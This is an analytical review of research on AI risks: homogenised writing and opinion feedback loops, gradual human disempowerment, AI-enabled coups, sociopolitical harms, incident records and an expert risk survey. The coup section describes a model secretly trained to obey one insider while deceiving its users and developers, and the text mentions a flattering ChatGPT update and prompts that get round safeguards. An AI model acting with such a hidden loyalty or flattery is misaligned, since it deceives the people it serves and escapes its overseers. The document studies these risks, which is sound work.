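An assistant that takes no side could still narrow culture by giving millions of people much the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 real requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They represented the meaning of each answer numerically and scored how similar the answers were, with a score near 1 for answers that mean almost the same thing. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model used some of the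 same phrases.

These scores look more alarming than they should because Jiang and colleagues compare them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times that share. Some of the sameness therefore remains under the fairer comparison, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the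 unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

Neither paper compares the models' answers with people's, so neither can show that the models are more alike than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. In their sample, 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

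The evidence is better on how AI tools change people's own writing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. One of three ordinary assistants, with no instruction to take a side, then wrote another version based on the person's rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time. About 10,000 readers then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

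When writers used AI, readers rated them as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme (4.5) and much more informative (23.4), but less angry. The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated, partly because the assistants changed weak writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points in rated confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6, so a reader would find it harder to tell a person with firm convictions from one who was unsure.

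Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. Contestants increasingly chose 42 as the number that starts a program's random choices. Almost any number would do, but 42 was already a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and language models seem to have reinforced it. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no similar trend in how contestants solved the problems. This finding may not carry over to opinion writing, since a contestant can win by finding a better method, while someone writing an email gains little from an original idea.

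### An experiment to separate the causes

The sameness could come from models trained on similar data with similar methods, from a market in which a few products serve nearly everyone, or from users' habit of accepting the assistant's first suggestion. Jiang and colleagues do not determine which of these is responsible. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning writers to groups that differ in one factor at a time, with an additional group that writes without AI.

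| What the experimenter changes | The writing becomes more varied if sameness comes from |
|---|---|
| Developers train the models on different data, with different methods | Shared training |
| Writers use many existing products instead of one | A few products serving everyone |
| Writers set down their own ideas before seeing any suggestion | Habits of reliance |

The experimenter would also need to test the changes in combination, since a wider choice of products may help only if they run on different models. The study should measure the variety of ideas as well as wording, and it would have to last long enough for habits to form.

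Röttger and colleagues' study provides some of the data for this table. The assistants came from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and their average distortions were almost identical, at 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points. Spreading writers across these three products would therefore have made little difference. The writer's contribution mattered more. The average distortion was 10.5 points when the assistant received only a rating of the issue, but 4.8 to 6.0 when it received the writer's full paragraph. This supports the explanation based on habits, although a product that asked for a draft first would have a similar effect, and designing it that way would be a deployment choice.

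The first row is the hardest to fill, because only a few companies can afford to train several leading models in different ways. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arise because developers train models to produce text that human raters favour. If so, the fault is in the models but results from users' taste.

Deployment can also offset some of the effects of training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling images made its metaphors more varied by several measures. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the models may have been expressing much the same set of ideas in different words.

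### When a model learns from the people it teaches

Sameness would be more serious if it reinforced itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that it could, because models learn from people who have already learned from models. Their mathematical version concerns a group of N members, one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate some unknown quantity:

1. Each user repeatedly measures the quantity, with some random error, and forms a belief.
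2. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, which stands for how strongly it learns from people.
3. The AI reports the combined belief to everyone.
4. Each user adds this report to her own evidence, with a weight λ₂ for how far she trusts the AI.
5. The AI learns from the updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

The mistake is in the fourth step. The user treats the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of her own earlier belief. She counts her evidence twice, and the AI passes the error on to everybody else. In each full cycle, the confidence that users already had comes back to them multiplied by

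(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone converges on the truth as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever conclusion its early errors favored. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the old confidence quadruples in each cycle.

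As in the first example of the counterfactual test, the harm needs all three layers. Developers influence λ₁ when they decide how much to train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to ChatGPT's training. Users' trust, λ₂, is a social habit. How many people share one AI depends on the market. If the 100 users split evenly among ten separate AIs, the number falls from 4 to 0.4 and the echo dies out, provided the AIs do not learn from one another's users.

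The theorem is valid, but it relies on the strong assumptions that users never realise their own views have influenced the AI and that they never talk to each other. With millions of users, the number would pass 1 even at tiny levels of trust, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. The proof also concerns a quantity with a true value. Moral questions, such as whether the death penalty is just, may have no true answer, so the model is at best an analogy for moral views.

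There is some evidence that people defer to an AI in the way the model requires. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. But people give up a snap judgement about faces much more easily than a political conviction.

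Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on one of four contested topics from an online debating forum. Each repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions varied at first but gathered near one extreme. The simulation shows how lock-in might look, but it is weak evidence about people. The same model played every person and the authority, so the copies may have come to agree for reasons unrelated to feedback.

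For evidence from real use, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users. It rose among GPT-3.5 users, which the hypothesis does not predict. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

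This evidence is suggestive at most. Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is a poor record of what they believe, because they may not mention beliefs unrelated to the task.

### When a change of values counts as harm

The strongest reason for calm is that earlier technologies also made culture more uniform. Printing helped to standardise spelling and favoured some dialects over others, and broadcasting spread the accents and jokes of a few cities across whole countries. Societies lost some variety but gained much mutual understanding. Values also change all the time, so a critic of AI has to show more than a change in opinions or styles.

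A reasonable test is whether people would reject the change once they understood how it came about and had considered the alternatives. By this test, some effects of AI are welcome. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers rated the acceptability of an assistant making them seem clearer at 80.8 out of 100, but rated making them seem more extreme at only 35.0.

Yet the same writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. In a later study, warning people about the distortions did not change this preference. So the result of the test depends on whether reflection means what people say in general or what they choose with the two texts in front of them. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo the shift in their opinions. This is also hard to interpret,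 because they might have considered their new opinion and endorsed it, but they might equally have been reflecting with the opinion the assistant had given them.

The comparison with broadcasting is also limited because a listener knows that the voice on the radio is someone else's, while a writer who accepts an AI's suggestion thinks of the resulting sentence as her own. This makes the suggestion harder to notice and reconsider. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the idea began with him.

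Individual reflection can also miss a collective loss. Each of a hundred writers might be glad of a more polished paragraph, while their readers lose the variety that would have shown them what the writers were like and how strongly they felt. Ganz proposes that communities debate publicly and decide together when to use AI, which is a sensible but slow way to deal with such a loss.

Companies are unlikely to fix this on their own. Röttger and colleagues built a version of the assistant that generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position. It exaggerated people's views 55 per cent less, but it also made them sound less confident and less clear, and the share who preferred the AI's text fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. A company that offered this more faithful assistant would probably lose customers, as it would with a less agreeable chatbot,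 and they would include some who say they do not want their views exaggerated.

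## The argument that people could lose control while every AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI rebels, deceives anyone or misunderstands its instructions. The argument would still apply if developers had found a way to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, which is a separate danger.

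### Six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, sets out the argument as six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and thinking.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
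4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its targets more ruthlessly than a person would, which makes the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, since rich companies, for example, can influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose power step by step, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. People have obvious influence through votes and purchases, but they also have influence because institutions need their work and cooperation. This is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that needs tax revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated even if its ministers care nothing for them. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and a film studio needs people to write and watch its films. If AI can do the work, the people who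 used to do it can no longer get anything by threatening to stop.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Oil states are the closest real comparison. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) cites research which found that states funded by oil instead of broad taxation tend to be less accountable to their citizens. These states need less cooperation from their citizens, so they have less reason to offer them anything in return.

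AI could have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government raises 90 billion euros a year from people's work and 10 billion from AI companies. Citizens demand a better health service, which would cost 10 billion a year, and threaten strikes that would halve the tax from work. A government that cared only about its budget would give in if the strikes would cost it more than improving the health service.

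| Stage | Tax from work (€bn) | Tax from AI companies (€bn) | Loss from strikes (€bn) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 10 | 45 | Pay for the health service |
| Later | 40 | 80 | 20 | Pay for the health service |
| Later still | 10 | 190 | 5 | Ignore the strikes |

By the last stage the government has twice as much money as at the start and could easily afford the health service, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for it. That reason disappears when the tax from work falls below 20 billion. Nobody would notice at the time, because total revenue is rising and no law has changed. Citizens would discover their loss only when they next demanded something.

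People could then lose control in other areas too, even though every AI does exactly what its owner asks. The AI companies now provide most of the state's revenue, so they can press for favourable laws by threatening to move abroad. Police forces that use AI surveillance need fewer officers, so it matters less if some officers refuse an order. Media companies use AI to make entertainment that is harder to put down, which leaves people less time to organise.

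The example leaves out elections and ministers who want to help people. Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil, and its democracy is still healthy, so a state can stay accountable without depending heavily on taxes from work. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the pattern in oil states is due to oil.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI might be worse than oil because it might eventually weaken people's economic, ideological, military and political leverage all at once. Oil money, by contrast, doesn't replace soldiers, teachers or tax inspectors. The four categories come from the sociologist Michael Mann's account of the sources of social power. In the past, people who lost one kind of leverage could often use another. When a rich elite captured the government, for instance, the threat of unrest could still force it to make concessions.

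### Why obedience would not be enough

Aligning an AI with its user gives that user more control over the AI. But many of the most powerful AIs would work for companies and governments, which compete with one another and can each gain by replacing people with AI.

Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps people in charge of most decisions and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other hands most decisions to AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the second company has 79 per cent of their combined business, although neither has changed its policy. AI could end up running most of the economy in this way even if most managers wanted people to stay in charge.

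Managers would also find it harder to reverse course. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AIs and sees the share price plummet because the AIs had the better strategy. Officials might no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. An agreement among all competitors could remove the pressure, but it would have to cover rival countries as well as companies.

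Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential because they think the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish. If AI-run companies made up most of the economy, they might bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people could pay. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capability to widespread use, lost jobs, and people who cannot afford basic needs.

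The hardest part to establish is that the loss of control would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a concentration of power does not amount to permanent disempowerment unless the available ways of correcting it also fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain that they could fail because losses in each system weaken people's ability to resist in the others. This makes recovery harder, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is, and notes that some might look like a utopia, with benevolent AIs running society for happy people.

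### A faster route: coups with obedient AI

People could also lose control quickly because someone deliberately took it from them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the building where its opponents had gathered, an order that obedient military robots would have carried out.

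The report describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AIs loyal only to him. An insider could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone else. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Possibly days or weeks, after longer preparation |
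| Intent | Nobody has to want the result | A small group wants it |
| Who rules afterwards | Perhaps no person at all | The group |
| Main remedy | Change what companies and states gain by replacing people | Stop any small group from having sole control of the strongest AI |

In the coup scenario, a model with a secret loyalty obeys one insider perfectly while deceiving its other users and most of its developers, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions matter. The loyalty would be a fault in the model because it would be in the weights, whereas sole access to the strongest systems is a matter of deployment. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, setting rules that AI must not help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

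Some remedies for one danger could worsen the other. If many companies and countries have powerful AI, one group will find it harder to seize power, but competition to replace people with AI may become fiercer. An AI that refuses illegal orders protects well against a coup, but people have then handed it a judgement they used to make themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe.

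The two dangers can also add to each other. A state that has already automated most of its army and civil service needs only a change of leadership to become a dictatorship, even if it automated them purely to save money.

### Advice, ownership and resistance

Trustworthy AI advisers could presumably warn people that they were losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances.

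This is right about many decisions, particularly those that people can reverse. But a warning helps only if someone with power acts on it. Four advisory bodies and the National Ombudsman warned the Dutch government about its benefits system, but families kept losing their homes. AI advisers might do better if they also helped citizens to organise, which the Dutch parents found very hard to do alone.

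A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. That would keep each decision reversible in principle, but the people able to reverse it would mostly be companies and governments, and a company that would lose business by switching off its AI has little reason to do so.

Ownership is another possible protection. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, that if people own all the AIs, they also receive the profits and need not become poorer. This is a good reply to the claim that people would starve, if ownership is widespread or the state taxes the owners and shares out the money. But many people own no shares, and they would depend on the state's continued willingness to pay them, which weakens in the tax example.

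Income is also different from control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several mathematical measures of power and criticises one for confusing control with luck. That measure counts someone who influences nothing as powerful if she receives large rewards whatever she does. A citizen with a generous AI dividend and no say in its size would be in much the same position. She might be content, so whether she has suffered a catastrophe depends on how much one values the ability to decide for oneself.

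Voters would keep their formal power too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a control loop, in which people remove governments that stray too far from what they want. But a government can also control its citizens by restricting what they say or do, and those in power may be better placed to use AI for this. Elections could then continue but have less and less effect.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, nearly all the feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies contain unions, political parties, churches and angry voters. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a panic that ruins it. Fear of losing power to AI could produce strikes, bans or new parties long before the loss happened.

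This is a serious gap in the scenario, and resistance could well change the outcome, but only if it came early enough. In the tax example, strikes are effective until the tax from work falls below 20 billion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might decline too subtly for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority.

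The first claim, that institutions serve people fairly well now, is also open to doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers dispute the size of this gap in influence. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the first claim implies, but also less to defend themselves with, so the finding does not clearly make the scenario more or less likely.

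### How much depends on capability

The argument depends on capability more than its supporters sometimes suggest. If models stopped improving today, companies would still replace some workers, but governments would still need most people's labour for a long time. The full scenario therefore requires more capable models, and a successful ban on them would prevent it.

However, people could lose control even if AI did not surpass them at every task. In the tax example, the government stops giving in while people still do a good deal of paid work. Control depends on whether the economy and the state can carry on without the people who object, and they might be able to do so while nurses, plumbers and priests all still have jobs.

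Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the scenario also does not depend on AI systems having bad propensities. Solving alignment completely would therefore remove the danger he describes but leave this one mostly intact. The remaining remedies would be taxes on AI revenue, rules that keep people involved in certain decisions, and stronger democratic institutions, all of which belong to deployment or to social and cultural systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream of the model.

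This is a good argument that the social layer could be the main source of risk in a world with very capable, obedient AI. It is much weaker evidence that the social layer *will* be the main source, because it consists mostly of reasoning about incentives. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and, outside a few areas such as oil states, more evidence for its empirical claims. 80,000 Hours adds that there may be no good solutions, which could be a reason to work on something else but does not make the danger smaller.

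### A version that needs only present AI

In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) try to make the argument without relying on future capabilities. They define sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's ability to express its interests and realise them through accountable institutions. They think such risks can arise while AI is still helping people instead of replacing them.

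| | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | AI outcompetes people in most important roles | Present or near-term AI |
| Alignment assumed | AIs follow their operators' instructions | AIs follow instructions and have good values |
| How institutions fail | They no longer need people | They can no longer hear people or explain themselves |
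| Worst result | Permanent loss of power, possibly extinction | Badly weakened self-government |

The paper treats an institution as taking in demands from the public, processing them and reporting its decisions back. AI can interfere with each stage. One of the six problems the paper describes is an overloaded bureaucracy. Public comments and appeals used to take effort to write, so officials received no more than they could read.

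Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments a day and normally receives 800. If AI makes comments so easy to write that the agency receives 2,400 a day, its backlog grows by 1,400 a day. After a 60-day consultation, it has 84,000 unread comments, which would take 84 days to read. Every comment might be polite, accurate and sincere, so testing the model's outputs would reveal no problem. The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but the sorting system would then help determine which citizens the agency heard.

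This can happen without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert considerable time from running elections. AI would make this tactic easier and let far more people use it.

Another problem is that a government that buys an AI system also gets its developer's values. The company decides which requests the model refuses and how it presents sensitive subjects, so an elected government may be using a tool whose standards its voters never chose. A government can reduce this problem by adapting an open model, if it has the staff and computing power.

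Some of the paper's other evidence fits its premises less well. It cites the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 to show how AI could harden people's beliefs, but that model was misaligned. It also cites the fake robocalls that reached about 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged voters to save their vote for November. A model that refused to impersonate people could have prevented the calls.

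The same group's later working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, makes a weaker claim than the earlier title suggests. It says that overloaded agencies, floods of plausible content and the concentration of power would persist however well developers aligned their models. But it attributes more uniform opinions, hardened beliefs and the spread of developers' values partly to current alignment methods. Better methods for working out how a model reaches its outputs, known as interpretability, could also help with decisions that nobody can explain. On this account, changes to the model would help with about half of the seven problems.

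The ICML paper's version is easier to believe than the full scenario because every step is possible today, but the harm it predicts is also smaller and easier to reverse. The paper considers the objection that societies will adapt, as they did to printing and the internet, and replies that AI is developing too quickly. It also describes some quick adaptation. In 2024 Taiwan brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake celebrity advertisements, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Because the organisers chose the participants, nobody could flood the discussion, and AI helped ordinary people be heard.

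### Measuring people's influence

Evidence for gradual disempowerment would have to show that people's influence is falling, not just that they use AI more. Kulveit and colleagues list it as a research priority to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the example of someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. She has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants.

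Researchers have measured a few relevant things, with mixed results.

| Area | Possible indicator | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of income and tax that comes from people's work | Official statistics exist, but many things besides AI affect them |
| State | How often policy follows what ordinary citizens want | Gilens and Page's data end in 2002 |
| Culture | Variety of ideas in what people write and read | Some narrowing of style, with weaker evidence about ideas |
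| Individuals | Conversations that could seriously distort beliefs, values or actions | Each kind in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations |
| AI suppliers | Market share of the largest companies | Three companies had 88 per cent of one market |
| Public institutions | Officials' ability to work without AI | Mostly assumptions |

The 88 per cent figure, from a 2025 survey that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites, is the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Many companies therefore depend on a few suppliers, and a fault at one supplier could affect many businesses at once. The figure is not evidence that citizens have lost influence over those suppliers, or that the suppliers have gained influence over governments.

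The figures from Claude describe single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's place in whole systems. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AIs. If those teams are more efficient but express their human members' values less faithfully, competition could favour work that nobody quite intended. This is a plausible first stage of gradual disempowerment, but Sharma and colleagues did not examine teams or workplaces.

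The economic evidence is also hard to interpret. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research suggesting that since the 1980s automation has increasingly displaced workers instead of making them more productive. That trend fits the argument, but it began decades before modern language models. If labour's share of income fell further next year, economists would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of trade, weaker unions and older machines.

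Some of the precise-looking numbers for public institutions are assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long it would take before people could no longer recover control. It assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, based on studies of outsourcing and of individual skills, and tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent. If nothing else in the model affected capacity, an institution would lose half of it in about eight years at 8 per cent, 23 years at 3 per cent and just over four years at 15 per cent. The timing depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured in a government using advanced AI.

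Researchers could measure loss of control more directly by recording how often a company's board or a government department rejects an AI recommendation, whether its decision takes effect, and how much overruling the AI costs. Frequent agreement with the AI would be weak evidence of lost control, since the advice may be good. But if overruling the AI became steadily more expensive, or officials could no longer carry out their own decisions, people would be losing control even if they kept the formal right to decide. A government could test this now by occasionally asking a department to run a service for a week without AI.

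## What incident records and an expert panel show

A handful of cases cannot show how common each kind of harm is, or which kinds deserve the most attention. To answer those questions, some researchers collect reports of past harm, and others ask many experts what they expect. The results seem to conflict. A study of incident reports found that harm so far has had little to do with how capable the AI was, while a panel of 272 experts rated dangerous capabilities as severe as any other risk on its list.

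### Six ways AI has caused harm

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. By October 2025, about five years after its launch, it had more than 1,200 entries. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) looked for recurring patterns in how the use of an AI system led to harm. She started with more than 200 incidents from the database that her employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had already classified, and found six patterns, which she calls mechanisms. She then checked them on a random sample of 200 incidents, because the first set was not random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023.

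The layers in the last column follow the boundary rule and are not Hoffmann's.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Model and deployment |
| Misuse | A user does harm with it against the developer's intentions | Hackers who use ChatGPT for phishing | Mostly deployment |
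| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | Model and deployment |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition | Mostly model |
| Failure of human oversight | A person who should correct the system does not | Drivers who stop watching a partly automated car | Deployment and social |
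| Integration harm | A system that works as intended has bad side effects where people use it | Starbucks software that changed workers' shifts at short notice | Deployment and social |

AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders can rarely see which model a wrongdoer used. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200. Hoffmann classified most incidents as unintentional, which was the default for borderline cases without evidence of intent.

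The fault in an AI failure is usually in the model, but many of these systems failed because they were not capable enough. Bostrom and Carlsmith fear systems that are too good at what they do, so the count is weak support for the capability answer. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of them. A better algorithm would have avoided these errors. Deployment was also at fault, because neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

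Human reviewers often miss errors that look obvious afterwards. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious, which should have raised doubts about the software. The reviewers still classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis.

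Sometimes a person reviewing a system's output has good reason to defer to it. In many American states, doctors must consult a program called NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, before they prescribe certain drugs. In some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients in pain have trouble getting medicine they need. Training these doctors to question the score would not help much while they have legal reasons to follow it.

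### Harm and capability in the records

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. She criticises policies that use the computing power spent on training a model as a measure of its danger, because they don't cover careless uses of simpler systems. She bases her conclusion on the many cases in which a single-purpose system did harm, not on a calculated correlation. Like the Dutch benefits scandal, these cases show that weak systems can do serious damage, but not how the risk from each use changes as systems become more capable.

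Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple scoring systems make 10 billion decisions a year and cause 100 reported incidents, while advanced agents carry out 100 million tasks and cause 10. The database would contain ten times as many incidents from simple systems. But agents would be ten times as risky per use, with one incident per 10 million tasks compared with one per 100 million decisions. Comparing their risks requires knowing how often people use each kind of system, which news reports seldom include.

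A count of incidents is also a poor measure of the amount of harm, because one entry can cover a single event or a long series. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hoffmann thinks it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions over two years, but a simple count could give it the same weight as one offensive image.

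The database relies on journalists, so it contains too many striking stories. Hoffmann suspects it under-represents integration harm in particular. It also leaves out harms that don't occur as single events, such as the energy AI consumes, students' overreliance on it, and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Gradual disempowerment would be missing for the same reason. Because most of these harms involve deployment or social systems, the database probably understates the harm from both.

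The incident record has the opposite bias for abilities that none of its systems yet had. Records of systems that could not take over a country give no evidence of how much that ability would matter, as Lewontin's argument about samples implies.

### How the expert panel worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

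For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial (up to 99 deaths), severe (up to a million deaths) and catastrophic. The scale also covered financial losses, violations of rights and privacy, and other kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study. They answered once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

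These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
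| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5 and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic measures: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

A catastrophe on this scale need not kill anyone. A financial loss of 100 billion dollars is enough, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The 21.5 per cent therefore covers catastrophes without deaths, and the experts may have thought a million deaths much less likely.

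Average severity is also a poor measure of expected harm. An expert who is certain that a risk will kill 50 people gives it a 3. Another who thinks it equally likely to cause almost no harm or to kill several million people also gives it an average of 3, because (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3. This could explain why dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie on severity but differ by about five percentage points on the chance of catastrophe. That difference is itself uncertain because the margins of error overlap (16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics).

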